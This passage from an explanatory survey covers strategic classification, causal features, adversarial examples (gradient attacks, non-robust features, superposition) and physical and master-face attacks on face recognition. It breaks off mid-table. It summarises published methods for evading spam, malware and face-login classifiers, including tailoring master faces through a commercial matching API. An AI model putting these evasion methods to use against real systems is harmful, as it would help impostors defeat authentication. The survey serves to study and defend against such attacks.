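When chance also affects the label, these guarantees disappear and the bank faces a trade-off. Góis and colleagues split the log loss after adaptation into three parts. The first is randomness that no classifier can predict. The second is the loss from missing relevant information, which is larger for a causal classifier because it doesn't use non-causal features such as education. The third, transfer error, arises when relations learned from old data no longer hold. The best causal classifier for the old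 data has no transfer error, so its total loss has an upper limit. A classifier that uses every feature has more information, but its transfer error can be arbitrarily large. Which classifier does better depends on how much people change the non-causal features.

The experiments support the theory but are mostly simulations with one causal and one non-causal feature. As simulated people became willing to put more effort into changing their features, the best classifier gave the non-causal feature less weight and eventually ignored it. When people put in more effort than the training had allowed for, the classifier that used only the causal feature stayed accurate, but the one that used both did not. Góis and colleagues also report tests with real values for the observed features, but none in which real people adapted.

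The theorem is about income itself, but a bank usually sees a payslip, which is an effect of income. An applicant can forge a payslip without earning more. A causal feature therefore protects the bank only if changing the recorded value requires changing the real one.

### Evidence against causal features

Causal features have done poorly in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested them on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train a model in some and test it in another. They used published research and expert advice to decide which features clearly cause the label. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking. Other features, such as high blood pressure, were effects.

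In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causal features, both in the original domains and in the new one, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label for everyone. In five tasks, the data included features that were clearly effects of the label, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain every time.

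One reason is that causal features were scarce. For example, the causal model for predicting deaths in hospital had 5 of the 7,491 available features. A broader selection that included features with a plausible but uncertain causal role did better than the strict one, but no better than using all the features. Nastl and Hardt also tested training methods designed to find stable causal relations, which did not help. They say their results don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They also say supporters of causal methods should provide real datasets where the methods succeed.

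Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the datasets were a weak test of the non-causal features. In the three tasks where causal models fell furthest behind, many non-causal features had almost the same relation to the label in every domain, while that relation varied greatly for some supposedly causal features, such as place of birth in a task about income. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or that hidden factors were influencing the results.

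They also simulated data in which the relation can change:

y = ax + s · (b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal features, and s is the strength of the relation between r and the label. In training, s is 1. The model with all features did better when s stayed at 1 in testing, but the causal model did better when s was −1, which reversed the relation.

The formula also shows how large the change has to be. Let V be the variance of b·r and let the noise have variance 1. If the non-causal features average zero and are independent of x, the expected squared errors are

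all features: 1 + (1 − s)²V
causal feature only: 1 + s²V

These are equal when s is one half, so in this model dropping the non-causal features helps only if their relation to the label loses more than half its strength. Nastl and Hardt found in simulations that causal features do better only when the shift is strong. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) similarly conclude, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that benchmarks test causal methods properly only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain.

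In another reply, *When Shifts Happen* (2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues accept Nastl and Hardt's result and explain it by hidden common causes. They study cases where an unobserved factor influences both the features and the label and is more common in some domains than in others. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions because it carries information about the hidden factor. In their comparison, a standard method based on decision trees was 77.0 percent accurate in new domains with all features and 69.9 percent with only the causal ones.

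### Natural change and deliberate gaming

None of these datasets tests what happens when people try to fool the classifier. When a model moves from one group of patients to another, nobody chooses which features will change. High blood pressure remains a sign of diabetes, and patients have no reason to hide it. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) points out that predicting a disease from its symptoms assumes that nobody will ever intervene on the symptoms.

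People who game a classifier intervene on the features that change its decision with the least effort. Their changes therefore depend on the classifier, and can easily exceed the break-even point of one half. They can even reverse the relation between a feature and the class. Once every spammer in the earlier example has forged feature B, only wanted mail still has the value "spam", so that value now indicates wanted mail.

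Nastl and Hardt's study thus provides strong evidence that engineers should use all features when data change naturally, but little evidence about gaming. The studies on the other side, by Horowitz and Rosenfeld and by Góis and colleagues, do examine adaptation, but only in simulated people whose costs and causal relations the researchers chose. No study discussed here compares causal and non-causal features on people who really adapted to a classifier.

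### What this means for spam and face login

Improvement has almost no role in face authentication or spam filtering. An impostor can't become the account holder. A bulk sender could improve by getting the recipients' permission, but a fraudster has no use for that. The zero-error theorem doesn't apply here because it requires that everyone in the uncertain range be able to earn acceptance with limited effort. Without causal features, Horowitz and Rosenfeld's causal model reduces to Hardt and colleagues' original model, in which all adaptation is gaming.

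Nearly everything a spam filter or a face login observes is an effect, so the advice to use causal features would leave them with almost nothing to use. More useful advice is to rely on effects that attackers cannot remove without defeating their own aim. This is an inference from the results of the papers above and from how the two systems work, and none of the papers states or proves it as a general rule.

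The closest precedent is the experiment in *Strategic Classification*, which used 7,076 short posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviews of local places. Hardt and colleagues based the cost of a change mainly on the revenue a spammer would lose by making it, not on the work involved. Deleting a link or a phone number takes a second, but the post may then be useless to the spammer, so they set the cost of these deletions at 1 per unit. Gaining followers also cost 1, while adding words or capital letters cost 0.1. They call the exact values rather arbitrary.

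A feature that spammers can't remove is useful only if it also distinguishes spam from wanted mail. Most spam needs to give the recipient a way to respond, but so do newsletters and invoices, so the presence of a link is weak evidence of spam. Spammers who can't do without a link or a phone number can still change it, for example by registering a new domain name for the link. A feature is therefore only as hard to forge as the easiest substitute that still serves the attacker's aim.

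For face login, the rule is reversed, because an impostor mainly has to supply something that is missing. The system needs to detect effects of the owner's presence that are hard to imitate, such as the detailed shape of the face. The original rule still applies to traces of the fake itself. For example, a printed photo is flat, and an impostor can't remove the flatness without making a different and more expensive fake.

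Applying the rule too strictly would throw away useful evidence, just as restricting a model to causal features does. An email's wording, like feature B, is still worth using as long as few enough spammers disguise it.

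## Adversarial examples and non-robust features

A reader could notice good words added to a spam email, but image classifiers can also fail because of changes that people barely see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier err. Barely visible changes cause errors partly for the same reason that good words do, but researchers still disagree about the rest of the explanation.

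### Small changes that flip the decision

Two groups described such attacks in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They treated evasion as an optimization problem, starting from a malicious file and repeatedly changing its features in the direction that lowered the classifier's score fastest. The detectors were easy to evade. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that in early attacks, adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get past a linear detector, and that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too. *AdversariaLib* (2016) demonstrates the method on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack gradually alters the pixels of a 3 until the classifier labels it a 7.

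Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep neural networks and introduced the term "adversarial example". For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The search found a barely visible change for every image on every network tested. AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches.

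Random changes to an image cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. One network that read handwritten digits made no errors on its training images when they contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 fooled it on every image. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a separate set of digits. An explanation therefore has to cover why such small changes work and why they often fool other networks too.

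### The linear explanation

Some researchers suspected that deep networks fail in this way because they are extremely nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. Their argument starts with a classifier that adds up weighted inputs:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight by ε and decreases every input that has a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

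ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every change.

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and a classifier's weights are all either 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. Changing one pixel shifts the score by only 0.005, but changing all 1,000, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 5. If the score is the log-odds of the right answer and starts at 3, it falls to −2, and the probability of the right answer drops from 95 percent to 12 percent.

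Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each pixel is made lighter or darker at random, the score typically moves by about 0.16, because the total grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The attacker's changes move the score over 30 times as far because they all shift it in the same direction.

The good-word attack on a naive Bayes filter uses the same arithmetic. In the earlier example, each added word was three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam.

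| | Good words | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 5 | 1,000 |
| Effect of each change | Divides the odds by 3 | Divides the odds by about 1.005 |
| Combined effect | Divides the odds by 243 | Divides the odds by about 148 |

The two attacks have different limits. A spammer wants to add few words and so picks the ones with the most weight. An attacker altering an image can change any number of pixels, but each only slightly, and so changes all of them, including those with little weight. If the weights didn't shrink as the number of pixels grew, 10,000 pixels would allow a shift of 50 instead of 5.

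Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent when they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

### Gradient attacks

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it does have a gradient for each image. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, giving how fast the network's loss would rise if that pixel became slightly lighter. A gradient attack uses these numbers to adjust the image while the network's weights stay fixed. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights instead.

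The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

change = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

This change is exactly the worst possible one for a linear classifier, and approximately the worst for a deep network that behaves almost linearly near the image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. One step made a deep network misclassify 89.4 percent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

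A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Whenever the total change exceeds the limit, it moves the image back to the nearest one within the limit. Calculating the gradient requires white-box access to the model, but an attacker without it can use a substitute model.

The linear explanation accounts for the size of the effect, but it doesn't settle whether the pixel patterns an attack changes carry real information about the label or are accidents of one network's training.

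### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these patterns are informative. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

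E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

To define robustness, they let an adversary choose the most harmful change δ from a set of permitted changes Δ(x). A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees with the label on average after that change:

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature clearly helps predict the correct label on unaltered data, but an adversary can alter the inputs so that the feature points, on average, to the wrong label.

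The two-feature spam filter from earlier fits these definitions. Spam is labeled +1 and legitimate mail −1, and each feature is +1 when it indicates spam and −1 when it indicates legitimate mail. Feature B, the wording, matches the label 90 percent of the time, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the permitted changes include any rewording, the adversary can always make B disagree with the label, and its worst-case usefulness is −1. Feature A, the age and traffic of the linked site, has a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If no permitted change affects it, its worst-case usefulness is also 0.6.

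Ordinary training still leads the classifier to rely more on B, because B is more useful. Ilyas and colleagues argue that image networks likewise use faint pixel patterns because they help predict the label, and that these patterns are as natural to a classifier as a tail or ears.

### Training on images stripped of non-robust features

If this is right, a network trained in the ordinary way on images without non-robust features should be harder to fool. Nobody can list those features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network already made robust by adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until the robust network's last internal layer responded almost as it did to the original. They gave the altered image the original's label. The features that the robust network uses still predicted the label in the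 new images. The other features came from the unrelated images and should have predicted nothing.

As a control, they made a second set of images in the same way, but with an ordinary network. A network trained in the ordinary way became much more robust when it learned from the first set, but hardly more robust when it learned from the control set.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy on the original test images and on the images after attacks with two limits on the change per pixel.

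| Training | No attack | Limit of 3/255 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on the stripped images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on the control images | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 3.7 to 42.2 percent, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data. But the benefit disappeared under the stronger attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also reports little protection. One network trained on stripped images was 12.4 percent accurate under a more reliable attack with a limit of 4/255.

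Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on the stripped images had gone back to using non-robust features. Their explanation is that robust features contain non-robust ones, and that the features a network uses depend on both the image and how the network processes it. Cleaning the data therefore doesn't determine what a network learns from it.

### Training on images that look mislabeled

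The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classified the image as that class, and relabeled it to match. For example, a picture of a dog, altered slightly toward "frog", was labeled a frog in the new training set, though to a person it still looked like a dog.

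They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. In one version, they chose the target class at random, so an image's visible content was unrelated to its new label. In the other, they gave all images from the same original class the same target, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong class.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
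|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10 percent of the time. If the adversarial changes had been meaningless noise that happened to fool the first network, the new network could not have learned from them to recognize real frogs. In the version with fixed targets, every dog in training is labeled "frog", so a network that relied on visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and do worse than guessing. The new network got 43.7 percent right because it had also learned the faint patterns, which are present in unaltered photographs and indicate the correct class there.

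Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-target version of the experiment on five collections of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). Training a network only on the altered images gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 81.6 percent for detecting pneumonia, where guessing gives 50 percent, and 59.2 percent for classifying tissue samples, where guessing gives 11 percent.

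They also trained networks to rely mainly on robust features. These networks were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on ordinary test images, but in four of the five collections they were 8 to 33 points more accurate on images with blur, noise or similar defects. Non-robust features can therefore fail without an adversary, at least when small images are artificially damaged. They did not test images from other hospitals, and training on damaged images might have reduced the difference.

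### Why adversarial examples transfer

The second experiment also suggests why an image made to fool one network often fools another. If the faint patterns are properties of the data, two networks trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, so a change that reverses a shared pattern will mislead both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the altered images with fixed targets, all made to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. This result fits that explanation, although five designs are a small sample.

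### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that don't fit the non-robust features account. He trained a target network and ten others like it on CIFAR-10, then searched for changes to images that fooled the target while the other ten still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the target 98.6 percent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for an ordinary gradient attack.

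He then repeated the mislabeling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples correctly classified 23.7 percent of real photographs, compared with 2.5 percent for one trained on his examples. His changes contained nothing that helped a network recognize real objects, so he calls them bugs.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile feature. He generated images that were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and gave 10 percent of them the wrong label. A simple rule based on brightness can classify these images even after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A deep network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

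Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw support for their account of transfer, since the examples that carried no useful feature were the ones that failed to transfer. Both points are sound. Nakkiran shows that non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples, but does not refute the evidence that these features exist and that ordinary attacks exploit them.

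Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds are. They ran each successful adversarial example through four other networks trained in the same way as the target and measured how much the average output changed. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the difference between real images of the two classes. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255, 64.3 percent of the examples scored below 0.1, so they were probably bugs. The share fell to 39.6 percent at 3/255 and 0.2 percent at 8/255. Very small changes often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit features that networks share. The cutoff of 0.1 is a choice, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds blend into each other.

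### Do non-robust features help with other tasks?

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are useful beyond supervised learning. Ilyas and colleagues had tested them only in that setting, where a network learns from labels. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn from images without labels, by matching two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple classifier to what the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images.

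On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under all four training methods, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

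This result weakens the claim that the patterns capture something essential about frogs or dogs. An attacker can still exploit them as long as the target classifier uses them. The result is also compatible with the 2019 definition, which only requires that a feature predict the label.

### The superposition account

A newer explanation concerns how a network stores features. An internal layer produces a list of numbers, and a network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents 100 features there, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. When a later layer reads the strength of feature j, it also picks up some of the others:

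reading of j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can slightly activate many. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 changes the reading of feature j by 0.5. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear explanation, but over a network's internal features instead of pixels.

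Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small models to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and found that models with more superposition were easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In full-sized image networks they could not control superposition or measure it directly, so they used an indirect sign of it, which was how accurately a second network could reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features. Reconstruction was more accurate for robust networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that other differences between the networks could explain this result.

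Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which each input is evidence for one class and the correct class is defined as the one with the most evidence, so no input is a misleading proxy. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, the network's features overlapped and attacks succeeded, in a direction that closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps. Only 5 percent of attacks transferred between networks trained on unrelated inputs, compared with 98 percent when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

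The predictions matched the results less closely in image classifiers. When the researchers reduced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network to two dimensions, the correlation between an attack's predicted and actual side effects on the other classes was 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, it was 0.16. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

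The superposition account can fit the results of the mislabeling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes activate overlapping mixtures of useful features, from which a new network can learn. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts more directly. He gave small models 30 strong features and 70 faint ones to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the models drop all the faint features and keep all the strong ones, leaving fewer to overlap. But the faint features were so weak that a permitted adversarial change could overwhelm any of them, and the models reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them. The experiment therefore shows how the accounts could fit together but doesn't establish that they do in real networks.

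### How far the comparison with spam goes

Like a weak proxy, a non-robust feature predicts the label in past data, and someone can change it without changing the label. But removing every weak proxy from the data would not prevent all adversarial errors, because the bugs that Nakkiran found don't predict anything, and Stevinson and colleagues fooled networks whose inputs were all genuine evidence.

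Spam and adversarial images also differ in who decides which changes count. In spam, the attacker decides, and a new wording is acceptable if it still sells the product. For adversarial images, researchers usually set a numerical limit on pixel changes as a stand-in for what people notice. This treats every change within the limit as easy to forge and every change beyond it as impossible. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that features are non-robust only "under a human-selected notion of similarity".

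Non-robust features are also harder to name than earlier proxies. Graham could see that his filter relied on the code for bright red, and Cylance could remove the features that were easiest to manipulate. A developer can't delete a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues note that even for their linear classifier, the most damaging pattern has no recognizable connection to 3s and 7s. However, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging the changes computed for many networks made recognizable shapes appear, including the outline of a frog, so some of these features may be nameable. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors falls in between, because it used gradients but changed keywords that anyone could read.

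Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers seldom need imperceptible changes. They criticized research on defenses for assuming that the attacker is given an image and may alter it only slightly, without saying which real attacker faces that restriction. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. A spammer can write a new message as long as it still makes the offer, and a phone thief can hold anything in front of the camera to try to unlock the phone.

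Attackers can hide even large changes from people. Recipients saw no difference when the emails that Barracuda described contained hidden stories, but a filter that reads the code received almost a different email. A classifier that fails on tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who is free to make larger ones, and withstanding every tiny change may not protect it when a spammer rewrites the message.

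## How face matching works and how it is fooled

Someone trying to fool a face login can usually change only what is in front of the camera, not individual pixels in the image. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how the system turns that image into a decision.

### From image to decision

The software first finds the face in the image, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and other features are in standard positions. A neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, usually a list of several hundred numbers. The system compares this with the embedding it stored at enrollment and accepts the face if the two are similar enough.

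Most current systems scale each embedding to length 1, which makes every face a point on a sphere. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, which for length 1 is

similarity(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the phone had stored (0.6, 0.8) for its owner:

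| Face at the camera | Embedding | Similarity | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in good light | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | Accept | Accept |
| Look-alike | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | Accept | Reject |
| Owner in dim light | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.60 | Accept | Reject |
| Stranger | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 | Reject | Reject |

The lower threshold accepts the look-alike, and the higher one rejects the owner in dim light. No threshold classifies all four cases correctly, because the owner's score in dim light is lower than the look-alike's.

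A face matcher's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it rejects. These rates describe the matcher alone, whereas a login system's false accept and false reject rates also depend on its other parts, such as fake detection.

### Current error rates

NIST continually tests face matchers that developers send in. It reports each matcher's false non-match rate at a fixed false match rate so the results can be compared. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by a competing vendor, lists the results as of October 19, 2026, when NIST's table had one algorithm from each of 451 developers.

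| Images compared | False match rate | Lowest false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head turned 45 degrees or more between photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unsupervised kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

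The best matchers rarely fail on good photographs, but poor images cause many errors. With kiosk photos, even the best matcher rejects about 1 in 30 pairs of photos of the same person.

In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), a researcher at the vendor ROC, noted that accuracy on mugshots had barely changed in three years. He asked whether the remaining errors come from twins, bad images or wrong labels, and suggested testing at false match rates of 1 in 10 million or lower. He also noted that no ongoing benchmark measures how well matchers compare a selfie with an identity card, although banks use this check widely.

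Logins don't need thresholds as strict as those for border control. NIST's revised login guidelines lower the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

### What training leaves untested

Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, so that images of the same person end up close together on the sphere and images of different people end up far apart. ArcFace, one of the matchers tested in Fitzsimmons and Czajka's *Ghost Attack* (2026), requires a safety margin between people. During training, each person has a reference direction. An image counts as well placed only if

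angle to the person's own direction + margin < angle to anyone else's direction

With a margin of 30 degrees, for example, an image 40 degrees from its own person's direction must be more than 70 degrees from everyone else's.

The people in these photographs were not trying to look like anyone else, so training doesn't penalize a network for confusing people who wear, for example, specially printed glasses. NIST's tests also use only "zero-effort impostors", people who make no attempt to pass as someone else, although the tests pair people of the same gender, who are harder to tell apart than people paired at random.

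### Printed eyeglass frames

An attacker may want to evade recognition or to impersonate a chosen person. Evasion only requires moving the embedding far enough from the attacker's own, in any direction, while impersonation requires moving it close to the chosen person's. Evasion is useful against a camera that searches for wanted people, but it can't unlock someone else's phone.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attempted both with eyeglass frames. Their first gradient attack altered whole faces in digital images and always worked. But its changes averaged 1.7 per pixel, far less than the average error of 22.9 caused by printing and scanning an image. They therefore made larger changes and confined them to the frames, where a colorful pattern looks like a design. Printing a frame cost about 22 cents.

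Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They attacked two networks whose internals they knew, one that recognized 10 people and one that recognized 143. Both included the wearers and several celebrities. Evasion succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of the images, depending on the wearer and the network. The results for impersonation varied more:

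| Wearer | Target | Network | Success without a threshold | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Milla Jovovich | 10 people | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Second | Third wearer | 10 people | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Third | Clive Owen | 10 people | 16.1% | 0% |
| First | John Malkovich | 143 people | 100% | 100% |
| Second | Colin Powell | 143 people | 16.2% | 0% |
| Third | Carson Daly | 143 people | 100% | 100% |

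Without a threshold, the network chose the most likely person. With one, it also had to assign that person a probability of at least 0.85 when choosing among 10 people, or 0.90 among 143. On ordinary images, the 0.85 threshold eliminated false acceptances, and the network still accepted 92.3 percent of genuine attempts. The 0.90 threshold left a false acceptance rate of 0.4 percent. Eliminating those errors too would have reduced the share of genuine attempts accepted from 92.0 to 41.4 percent.

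The third wearer could not evade the smaller network until he put on larger frames. He was the only one of the ten people it was trained to recognize who wore glasses in the training photographs, so Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network used glasses as evidence of his identity. If so, glasses would be a very weak proxy, because anyone can put on a pair.

The experiment showed that a worn object can make a face recognition network mistake the wearer for another person, but it provides little evidence about modern phones. The attackers had full access to the networks, which chose from a short list of people instead of comparing a face with one stored embedding. The same researchers later trained a network to design the glasses, in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018).

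### Recent physical attacks

Attackers rarely know the internals of a commercial matcher, but they can calculate a pattern on a substitute model. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes getting such patterns to work on unknown commercial systems as a central challenge. It also notes that flat accessories are less effective against these systems and can be caught by fake detection.

Some researchers have therefore printed three-dimensional face coverings with a calculated shape and texture. The survey describes physical tests in which these coverings got past four commercial fake-detection services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) cautions that physical attacks often require special equipment, custom-made objects or separate calculations for each person.

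Evasion can take less preparation. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) demonstrates patterns that keep commercial cameras from recognizing a person who displays them on a phone screen. The researchers calculated the patterns using substitute models, without access to the cameras' software.

Other attacks show the camera the target's face. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites an earlier finding that state-of-the-art matchers are highly vulnerable to T-shirts printed with a face. It also cites successful impersonations with high-quality makeup.

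Fitzsimmons and Czajka used a pane of glass to reflect the target's face from a tablet toward a camera, which recorded a blend of that face and the attacker's. They tested 100 identities against five openly available matchers and report high match rates for all five. However, they set the thresholds at false match rates of 1 or 5 percent, which is 100 or 500 times what NIST's login guidelines allow. They also used pictures on a laptop instead of living attackers, and no camera measured depth with projected light the way Face ID does. The study shows that a blended image can fool current matchers at lenient thresholds, but the attack might fail at the thresholds a login would use.

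### Master faces

A master face is a single face that matches many enrolled people. An attacker who knows nothing about an account's owner could try a few master faces, much as a thief might try common passwords.

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) used a face-generating network to search for images that each match many people. In some cases, one face matched more than 20 percent of the people in LFW, a standard collection of photographs. An extended version, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), reports a three-dimensional face that matched over 32 percent of the people in another dataset. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) matched more than 90 percent of LFW's 5,749 people with 80 faces, more attempts than most logins allow.

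*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that master faces come from dense areas of the sphere, where a network has placed many people close together. If so, a master face exploits one network's mistakes and may not work on another network.

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* by running the published images through six newer matchers. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a master face matched on average between 0.01 and 0.31 percent of the people in a dataset. The original researchers had reported 17 to 22 percent at the same rate, but on the older matchers for which they had optimized the faces. On the newer matchers, the master faces' similarity scores looked like those of ordinary impostors.

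*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tailor master faces to a matcher the attacker cannot inspect. Many companies use a commercial matching service, such as Amazon Rekognition, and often disclose which one. Anyone can buy the same service and use it to compare their own collection of faces.

Each answer from the service gives the approximate angle between two embeddings. With enough answers, the researchers could reconstruct the embeddings' positions relative to one another, but not the orientation of the whole arrangement on the sphere. They didn't need the orientation, because rotating the sphere doesn't change how many people a point is close to. They picked the points that together were close to the most people, then generated faces to match those points. The queries to Amazon's service cost about $100.

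The table shows the share of people in LFW matched by at least one of the attacker's faces, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Matcher | Attempts | Random faces | Tailored master faces |
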